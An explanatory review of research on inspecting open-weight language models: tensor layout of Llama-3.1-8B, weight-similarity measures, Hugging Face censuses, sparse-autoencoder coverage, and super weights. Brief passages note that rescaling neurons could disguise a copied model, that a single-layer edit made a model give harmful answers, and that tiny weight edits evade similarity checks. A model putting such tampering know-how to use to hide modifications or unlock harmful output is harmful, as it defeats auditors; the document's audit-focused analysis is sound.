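# Have the Weights of Popular Open AI Models Been Systematically Inspected?

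## What does a weight file contain, and what would count as inspecting it?

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta and Google, publish the weights of some of their models as downloadable files, and these are called open-weight models. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of publicly available models on sites such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands.

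Anyone who downloads an open model can read every number in it, which customers of a closed model cannot do. How far anyone has used this access depends on what the files contain and what counts as inspecting them.

### Open weights, open data, open code

A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it produced them. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, weights alone are not enough. A fully open system must come with its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of that data, a full description of it is enough. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that training data is not the equivalent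 of source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from the data.

Meta released the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024 without a list of the documents the model was trained on. Anyone can download the weights after giving contact details and accepting Meta's licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, describes the training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data" of about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives more detail. It describes how the data was filtered and duplicates removed, and reports a final mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. But it only outlines the sources, so someone with the weights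 can run, alter and examine the model but has no list to check for a particular web page. The Open Source Initiative says that without training code or intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), auditors also cannot work out when a bias entered a model.

### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

The weights come as tensors, or arrays of numbers. Each tensor here is either a vector (a single list) or a matrix (a rectangular table). The index in mlx-community's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a converted copy of the instruction-tuned version of the model, lists all 291 tensors. Thirty-two identical-looking blocks contain 288 of them, with seven matrices and two vectors each, and the other three are outside the blocks.

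| Part | Tensors | Size of each | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 128,256 × 4,096 | 6.5% |
| Query | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 6.7% |
| Key | 32 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.7% |
| Value | 32 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.7% |
| Attention output | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 6.7% |
| Gate and up | 64 | 14,336 × 4,096 | 46.8% |
| Down | 32 | 4,096 × 14,336 | 23.4% |
| Normalisation vectors | 65 | 4,096 | 0.003% |
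| Output matrix | 1 | 128,256 × 4,096 | 6.5% |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) give the dimensions that determine the tensor sizes, which add up to 8,030,261,248 parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16.06 gigabytes. The four weight files in the converted copy are together about 34 kilobytes larger than that, which leaves room for the tensors' names and sizes and little else. The names give each matrix's position in the network, but nothing in the files describes what any row or column is for.

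The embedding holds one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model first looks up the rows for its input tokens. Each block then adds to these vectors in two steps.

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The query and key matrices produce short vectors for every position, and the match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how strongly the model draws on the earlier position. The value matrix produces the content to be carried over, and the attention output matrix mixes the results back into the main vector. Each block has 32 attention heads that work in parallel, for a total of 1,024 in the model. Four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are smaller.

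The second step is the feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately and holds 70% of all the parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for models of the same design:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x]$$

Here x is the incoming vector, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that pushes strongly negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The up matrix computes 14,336 quantities, the gate matrix controls how much of each gets through, and the down matrix turns the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of the 14,336 positions is one neuron, made up of a row of the gate matrix, the matching row of the up matrix and the matching column of the down matrix, or 12,288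 weights. The model has 458,752 neurons in total.

Before each of the two steps, the model rescales its running vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor from that step's normalisation vector. It does this once more after the last block, and the output matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

### Ways of looking at a model

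A researcher can analyse the stored numbers without running the model. This requires no test inputs and fairly little computing. In principle, it covers the model's behaviour on any text, because the weights determine that behaviour, but in practice it is hard to infer behaviour from the numbers.

Running the model gives more direct evidence of its behaviour. The researcher feeds in chosen texts and records activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single token produces 458,752 activations from the neurons alone. If a neuron has high activations on legal contracts and low ones on other texts, that is a clue to its function. This evidence covers only the texts tested, so a behaviour that needs an unusual trigger will stay hidden if the test set doesn't include that trigger.

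An inspector can also compare two sets of weights, most often those of a base model (one that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text) and a version that someone has tuned further. Subtracting one set from the other gives the weight difference, which for the popular tuning method LoRA is the product of two small matrices. The difference shows where the weights changed, but finding out what the change does usually requires running both models.

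These approaches overlap in real studies, and published measures of similarity between models use a mix of them. Zhang and colleagues compare six such measures, two of which need input data and four of which are computed from the weights.

### Cosine similarity and the spectrum

Two measures come up constantly in this literature. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For [3,4] and [4,3], the products sum to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The lists [3,4] and [6,8] score 1 because the second is twice the first, while [1,0] and [0,1] score 0 because they are at right angles. To compare matrices, researchers first flatten each one by joining its rows into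 a single list.

Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies. The matrix with rows [3,0] and [0,1] stretches a horizontal vector to three times its length and leaves a vertical one unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows [2,1] and [1,2] has the same singular values, but it stretches along a diagonal instead, turning [1,1] into [3,3] and leaving [1,−1] unchanged. The matrix with rows [2,2] and [2,2] has singular values 4 and 0 because it stretches vectors along one diagonal to four times their length and sends vectors along the other to zero.

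The full set of singular values is the spectrum of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values, so 9 and 1 in the first two examples. For one query matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, the spectrum reduces 16.8 million entries to 4,096 numbers, which loses considerable information. For example, the first two matrices above have identical spectra, although their flattened cosine similarity is only 0.8 and they map most inputs to different outputs.

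### Why raw weights are hard to compare

Two models that do the same thing need not have similar weights, because many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an invariance as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. The best-known example is reordering the neurons.

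Suppose a layer has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron uses only the first input, with weights [1,0], and the second uses only the second input, with weights [0,1]. The next layer multiplies the first neuron's result by 2 and the second's by 5, then adds them. Swapping the two neurons, along with the 2 and the 5, doesn't change the sum, so the network still computes the same function. But the flattened input weights change from [1,0,0,1] to [0,1,1,0], and the cosine similarity between those two lists is 0, which indicates no similarity.

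Reordering the neurons in a Llama block doesn't change the block's output, as long as each neuron's gate row, up row and down column move together. For a layer with 14,336 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits.

Scaling causes a similar problem. Han and colleagues describe it for networks with batch normalisation, a layer that cancels out any constant factor. Llama has no such layer, but some of its feed-forward weights can also be rescaled. The up matrix's output is only multiplied before it reaches the down matrix, so multiplying a neuron's up weights by 10 and dividing its down weights by 10 gives the same result apart from rounding. The neuron's gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because SiLU is not proportional to its input. The value and attention output matrices can be rescaled against each other in a similar way.

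Spectra avoid part of the problem. Both orderings in the two-neuron example have singular values 1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that their measure, a tail exponent that summarises how quickly the largest values of a spectrum fall off, stays the same when rows or columns are reordered or the whole matrix is multiplied by a single factor. The proof does not extend to scaling neurons one at a time. Multiplying only the first neuron's weights in the example by 10 changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1, which changes the shape of the spectrum. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but someone who wanted to disguise a copied model might do it.

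Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a finished model and changes its numbers slightly, without reordering the neurons. Neuron 5,000 is still in row 5,000 afterwards, so the two sets of weights can be compared directly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* covers eight pairings of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. None of the 291 to 339 tensors in a model was byte-for-byte identical after tuning, but the mean cosine similarity was above 0.99, and the size of the difference was under 13% of the size of the original weights. Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model that the study classes as independently trained, scored about 0.64. Large matrices with unrelated entries would score near 0, so this result may point to some shared ancestry.

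### Breadth, completeness and explanation

"Has anyone inspected the weights?" can therefore be a question about breadth, completeness or explanation, and a yes to one is easily mistaken for a yes to another. Breadth is the number of models a study examines. Completeness is how much of each model it examines. Explanation is how much of the examined part the researchers can account for by describing what each attention head or neuron contributes to the output, and on which inputs.

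It is easy to read every parameter in a model without learning what any of them do. For example, Hugging Face lists each weight file's SHA-256 checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Computing these checksums requires reading every parameter in the model.

Zhang and colleagues' own study is broad, covering up to 499 models. For each one, they compute a tail exponent for all seven matrices in every block. In Llama-3.1-8B, those matrices hold 87% of the parameters, so 224 exponents summarize about seven billion parameters. The exponents are useful for sorting models into families and estimating broad performance, but they do not identify what any component computes, and the method was never meant to. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* checks every tensor in its comparison of tuned models, but it covers only eight pairings and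 does not identify what the components compute either.

The opposite case is a researcher who works out exactly what one neuron does on every input. That would be a real explanation, but it would cover only 12,288 weights, about 0.00015% of one model. Going through the remaining neurons by hand at one minute each would take nearly four working years, not including the attention heads.

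## Which open models have researchers examined?

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, well above the hundreds of thousands that Zhang and colleagues mention. Many of these uploads are fine-tuned versions, compressed copies, or the same weights in a different file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's developers published only 54 of them.

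According to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, 1.5% of public model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and the total number of repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories, so examining the models people actually use is a much smaller job than examining all of them.

Among the big developers, Alibaba now has by far the most model downloads. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Developers also build on Alibaba's Qwen models more than on any other family. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models.

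### Censuses of model pages

The largest studies of this population did not open the weight files. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They downloaded each model's metadata, which records its name, licence, languages, task and download count, and the model cards, in which developers describe their models. The dataset is about 10 gigabytes, smaller than the weights of Llama-3.1-8B alone.

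Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models using metadata tags that identify each model's parent. They then compared the words in related models' metadata to measure their similarity. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Over successive generations, licences became more permissive and model cards became shorter. These findings describe how people label and document models. If two models had nearly identical metadata, this method would not detect any large differences in their weights.

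Other censuses have the same limit. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022 and analysed the 32,111 model cards it found. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads and derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gets slightly closer to the weights because it estimates each model's parameter count, partly from file sizes. The version under review covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' study of weight spectra covered 499 models, about one for every 6,000 repositories now on Hugging Face.

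### The Model Atlas

In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) propose a graph called the Model Atlas, in which each node is a model, stored with its weights, measured abilities and metadata. Arrows would run from each model to those made by changing its weights, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. Each arrow would also record the training data and settings used. Anyone could follow the arrows back from a model to find all the training data it inherited, or forward from a model with a known bias to find others that may share it.

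The atlas is still mostly a plan. Its first version charts about 63,000 models, roughly 4% of the 1.5 million on Hugging Face when the paper appeared, and relies on developers to voluntarily declare each model's parent. Horwitz and colleagues found that developers name a parent for fewer than 30% of models and report any accuracy figure for fewer than 15%.

Estimates differ on how many models have no documentation at all. Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a model card at over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another. Laufer and colleagues tried to download every card and found one for 67% of models, leaving about a third without. Even a model with a card may have little documentation. The shortest card they found was 11 characters long, and they noted a growing use of templates and automatically generated text.

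Horwitz and colleagues want to fill these gaps by inferring the missing properties from the models themselves, since the weights of every open model are available. Summarising existing documentation cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down, and stricter documentation rules for new uploads would not cover the millions of models already online. They also doubt that such rules would work, since programmers have long agreed that documenting code is good practice but rarely do it.

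They describe several ways to do this, with different costs:

- **Using the graph.** In a family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest scored neighbours in the graph predicted its score with a mean error of 3.1 points, against 8.5 for a simple baseline. This requires no access to the weights.
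- **Running the model.** A researcher can give every model the same inputs and use the responses as its description. Each input means another run of each model, which becomes expensive across a million models.
- **Reading the weights.** Because fine-tuning leaves the neurons in order, researchers can train ordinary machine-learning classifiers directly on the weights of models from one family. Existing classifiers of this kind take in only one layer at a time.

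The prediction from neighbours is useful, but it relies on the tendency of related models to perform alike. It would probably miss a model that differs from its relatives in some important way, which is the kind an inspector would most want to find. Horwitz and colleagues also acknowledge that most work on learning from weights is still limited to synthetic or simplified settings.

### What researchers do with the weights

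Published research gives a better idea of which models people have examined. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) is a review by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It started with eight model families, each with at least one model among the 100 most downloaded base models on Hugging Face and at least four appearances on the site's performance leaderboard. For each family, the reviewers took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract, and removed those that only prompted the model or mentioned it in passing.

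This left 258 papers published between 2019 and 2024 that needed access to the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. Mistral accounted for 66 of the 258, Llama-2 for 58, Llama-3 for 50 and GPT-2 for 49. Falcon had 12, the first Qwen release 11, and Qwen-1.5 and Phi-3 six each.

| Use of the weights | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a task or subject | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
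| Compression | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining on large datasets | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers fall into several categories. Five of the uses depend entirely on open weights. Fine-tuning and examining models mostly depend on them, but some companies let customers fine-tune or examine closed models in limited ways through an online service.

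Most of these papers changed a model to improve it or make it run more efficiently. About 70 examined one, but fewer than that studied stored weights, because Miller and colleagues' definition of examination also includes activations and architecture. Some of the work was still close to what an inspector would want. In one paper, researchers found that a small edit to a single layer could make a model give harmful answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance.

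The sample is a poor guide to current coverage because it ends in 2024 and selecting by citations favours older models. It includes neither Gemma nor DeepSeek, and the two Qwen families account for only 17 papers, although Qwen is now the most common starting point for new models. The counts also do not measure how much work exists on the best-studied models, because the sample includes at most 100 papers per family.

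### Feature dictionaries

More recent work on model internals often uses feature dictionaries. A dictionary is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's activations into simpler parts. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define with two equations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

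Here x is a list of activations from one point in the model, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ sets most of those strengths to zero. The second equation uses the few that remain to build x̂, an approximate copy of x, and training makes the copy as close as possible. Researchers then label each feature, for example "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it strongly. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates a step of the computation.

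Both tools describe what the model does on the texts researchers run through it. They have their own weights and do not explain the model's weights one by one. A dictionary can be larger than the model. For Qwen3-8B, each layer's autoencoder has 65,536 possible features for describing a list of 4,096 activations, with at most 50 or 100 features active at once. The encoder and decoder matrices for all 36 layers contain about 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model.

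Features can still be useful for finding the cause of a behaviour. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength and found a very active one associated with Chinese text. When they suppressed it as the model ran, without changing the weights, the Chinese disappeared. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the failure, but it is a single case and doesn't show which weights produced the feature.

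### Which families have them

Gemma has the most thorough coverage. McDougall and colleagues published dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders at three points in every layer and transcoders for every feed-forward layer, with separate versions for the base and instruction-tuned models.

*Qwen-Scope* covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. It has autoencoders for every layer, but only for the main vector that runs through the model. Fortune reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so seven is a small share, although many of the others are probably closely related to them.

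Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for one large and one small model. On Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAEs, the *gpt-oss-20b* page has a set by the researcher Andy Arditi for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Neuronpedia also lists one for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its much larger R1, so studying it reveals little about how R1 itself works.

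The table combines this with CSET's counts and the tensor-by-tensor comparison of base and tuned models in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*. The CSET column adds up the counts for all versions in each family, so a paper that used two versions from the same family counts twice.

| Family | Papers needing weights, 2019–2024 | Base and tuned weights compared | Models with feature dictionaries |
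|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 108 | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Qwen | 17 | Yes | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Gemma | | Yes | All five Gemma 3 sizes, Gemma 4 |
| Mistral | 66 | Yes | |
| DeepSeek | | | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| gpt-oss | | | gpt-oss-20b |

Research may exist even where a cell is blank. CSET did not select Gemma or DeepSeek, and gpt-oss came out after CSET's sample ended. Neuronpedia's list is also incomplete, so Mistral dictionaries may well exist elsewhere.

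These six are also a small part of the field. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers test open models and identified 37 families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

Covering every layer of a model does not capture everything in it. The Qwen Team removed extremely large activations from the training data because they made training unstable, so the dictionaries may describe them poorly. The large activations appeared most often at the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models. The Google DeepMind team behind the most complete set says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs".

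### The largest models

Researchers have mostly studied models that are small by current standards. Most of those in CSET's review have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues note that models of this size can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. The largest model in the table's dictionary column has 70 billion parameters. OpenAI says its larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion, and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, according to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*.

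The biggest releases of 2026 are larger still. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists a 952-billion-parameter model among the notable releases of June and July. The AI Wire's summary puts the year's largest model at 2.78 trillion parameters, about 40 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model's weights would take up more than 5 terabytes.

Many of these models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B every block processes every token. A researcher who records activations from a mixture of experts therefore needs a wider range of texts to see all the blocks at work, and could easily miss one that the model rarely uses. *Qwen-Scope* includes two mixtures of experts,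 but the larger has only 35 billion parameters.

The gap matters less if popularity is measured by downloads. The AI Wire reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, while models with over 100 billion account for 1%. But download counts leave out people who use a large open model through a company's website or app, which is the most practical option for anyone without a data centre.

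## Can one parameter matter on its own?

Removing one of a language model's billions of weights usually changes almost nothing, but Yu, Wang and colleagues, working at Apple, found exceptions. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about seven billion parameters, made the model produce gibberish. The paper calls such a weight a "super weight".

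### Finding the weight

All the super weights they found are in the down matrices of feed-forward layers. Each entry of a down matrix's output is a sum over neurons:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Here X_ik is the activation of neuron k at token i, W_jk is the weight in row j and column k, and Y_ij is entry j of the output. Normally the sum is made up of many small products. But if one neuron has a very large activation and its weight in row j is also very large, their product is far larger than the others. For example, with activations of [0.5, 300, −1] and weights of [0.1, 2, 0.1], the sum is 599.95, and the second neuron contributes 600.

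To find cases like this, the researchers run the model once on a short prompt and record the largest values that enter and leave the down matrix in each block. In Llama-7B, both spike in block 2 (the third block, since numbering starts at 0). The incoming spike is at neuron 7,003 and the outgoing one is at entry 3,968, so the super weight is in row 3,968 and column 7,003. The researchers then set this weight to zero and repeat the process until the largest spikes have mostly disappeared.

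Zeroing the Llama-7B weight cut average accuracy on seven standard tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, not far above the 30% or so that guessing would give. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When Yu and colleagues instead kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

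Yu and colleagues also published an index of 21 super weights in nine models, which Apple repeats on its website. Most of the models have between one and three, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Eighteen of the 21 are in the first five blocks, but one is in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks. When a Llama or OLMo model has several super weights, they share a row, so they all write to the same entry of the running vector. In the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, Yu and colleagues found the super weights at the same coordinates as in the base models.

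### From one weight to a massive activation

Other researchers had already noticed the huge values that super weights produce. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the subject back to Timkey and van Schijndel, who reported in 2021 that a few entries of GPT-2's internal vectors were extremely large. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues found similar outlier features in bigger models and showed that they were crucial to preserving a model's quality during compression. Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu described the most extreme cases in 2024 and named them massive activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues counted a model as having massive activations if its largest internal value was over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

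Yu and colleagues linked these values to super weights. In Llama-7B, the massive activation first appears right after the super weight, in the entry that matches the weight's row, and zeroing the weight shrinks the activation by 75%. Later blocks only add to the running vector, so the value stays the same through the rest of the model.

One effect of the super weight is to lower the probability of stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

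The massive activation is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation by hand, average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss, and perplexity was still 721. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places while the other five are well below, and the matches could be a copying error.

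### Why massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes certain early feed-forward layers as quadratic amplifiers. Each layer multiplies its gate and up results, so doubling a large incoming vector can double both factors and quadruple the product. In these layers the effect is very strong along one direction, and a token whose vector points that way gets a massive activation.

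Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single entry of the incoming vector can trigger massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, the first token's vector reached the second block's feed-forward layer with a value of 8.8 in entry 894 and values below 2 everywhere else. To test whether this entry was the cause, they gave the layer random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved each vector's largest number to entry 894, but not when they moved it to entry 0 or entry 1,742. Almost all of the output came from column 1,417 of the down matrix.

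Mao and colleagues found a trigger entry in all six models they examined. In Llama-2-7B, one of the two columns they identified is column 7,890 in block 1. Yu and colleagues' index lists that model's super weight in the same place. The two teams used different methods, so this is good evidence that they found the same mechanism. Shi and colleagues report that the normalisation vector just before the feed-forward layer also contributes. In Qwen3-4B, it boosts the first token far more than the others at the layer where the massive activation appears.

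Massive activations also seem to cause attention sinks, in which attention heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Mao and colleagues lowered the trigger entry until the massive activation disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next block fell from 89% to 46%. But Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed super weights. These results could both be right, because a quarter of Llama-7B's massive activation survives the removal. The model rescales each vector before attention, so a smaller activation that still dominates its vector would give the attention heads almost the same input.

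It is less clear why training produces massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that massive activations rise during pretraining at about the same time as the model's resistance to deliberately harmful changes in its token embeddings. They argue that massive activations make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. That could explain why training produces them, although the shared timing doesn't prove it. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) studies when they appear, which final weights alone can't show, using more than 150 checkpoints from each of nine Pythia models.

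### Do all models have super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag of Amazon Web Services repeated the removal experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). For five, they zeroed coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find. ARC-Easy is a test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

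| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | Published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
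| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five rows are a strong replication. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold after two weights were removed. However, Llama-3-8B isn't in the published index, so it is unclear where its coordinates came from.

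Comparing the weights before and after would barely reveal this damage. One down matrix in OLMo-1B has 16.8 million entries, and the large weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked are on average 58 times the size of their neighbours. If the rest of the matrix resembles those neighbours, a copy with one such weight set to zero would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 with the original.

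Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the last five rows that the super weight effect is not universal. But for those models they looked for the largest weights instead of using the activation search. There was already good reason to doubt that this would work, because Yu and colleagues had shown in Llama-7B that thousands of very large weights hardly matter, and that the one that does matter isn't the largest. The Amazon paper doesn't report both searches for any model, so we can't tell how often looking for the largest weights would find a known super weight. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the activation search may catch weights that the other search misses.

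At least two of the five models are worth re-examining. Mao and colleagues found massive activations, and the columns behind them, in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but did not try zeroing single weights in those columns. Subramanian and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports that tokens with extremely large internal vectors appear in almost all current models. A model could have massive activations without depending on any single weight, but the activation search takes one run per model, so it would be easy to check.

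Mixtures of experts provide better evidence against universality. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a blog post for the company Ceramic, applied the activation search to four of these models. All four had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text without them. Its three super weights are in the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identified as essential to the model.

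Wesel suggests that Qwen's method of spreading work across experts lets them specialise more, which leaves fewer backups if one fails, but he hasn't tested this. He also found that some activation spikes remained after he removed every candidate, so the other three models may have important weights elsewhere that this search can't find.

He also reports that the original method can depend on the prompt, since some spikes appeared with Apple's demonstration prompt but vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. Subramanian and colleagues checked for this problem in OLMo-1B with 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every sample, and the next most consistent position did so in only 63%. The spikes are therefore stable in OLMo-1B, but that doesn't make all nine positions super weights. The published index lists only two for this model, and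 the collapse in the table came from zeroing two.

### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether tuning only the few weights that matter so much could adapt a model efficiently. They tuned OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy training questions, freezing every weight except the ones they had selected.

| Weights trained | Number | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
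| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Largest weights and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the selected weights reduced the model to chance accuracy, while training the same number of random positions improved it slightly. So neither tuning so few weights nor tuning the down matrices is a problem in itself. Training only the largest weights of OLMo-7B also reduced it to chance, but the random comparison was not run on that model.

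Their explanation is that these weights act as powerful amplifiers, so changing them without adjusting the weights around them disrupts the whole model. Training changed them by 8% on average and by as much as 31%. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In a small Qwen model, they changed candidate super weights and random weights by the same tiny amount. A few candidates affected the model's error up to 72 times as much as random weights did, but the median ratio was 1.09, so a typical candidate had hardly more effect than a random weight.

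The paper is also inconsistent about which weights it trained. Its results describe them as the largest in the model, but its limitations section describes them as the published super weights. The index lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 trained positions must have come from elsewhere. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tuning very large weights than about super weights, and no run trained only the two known super weights. All the runs used the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, so a lower rate might have avoided the collapse. The comparison with random positions is based on a single run.

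## Can the function of a neuron or attention head be read from its weights?

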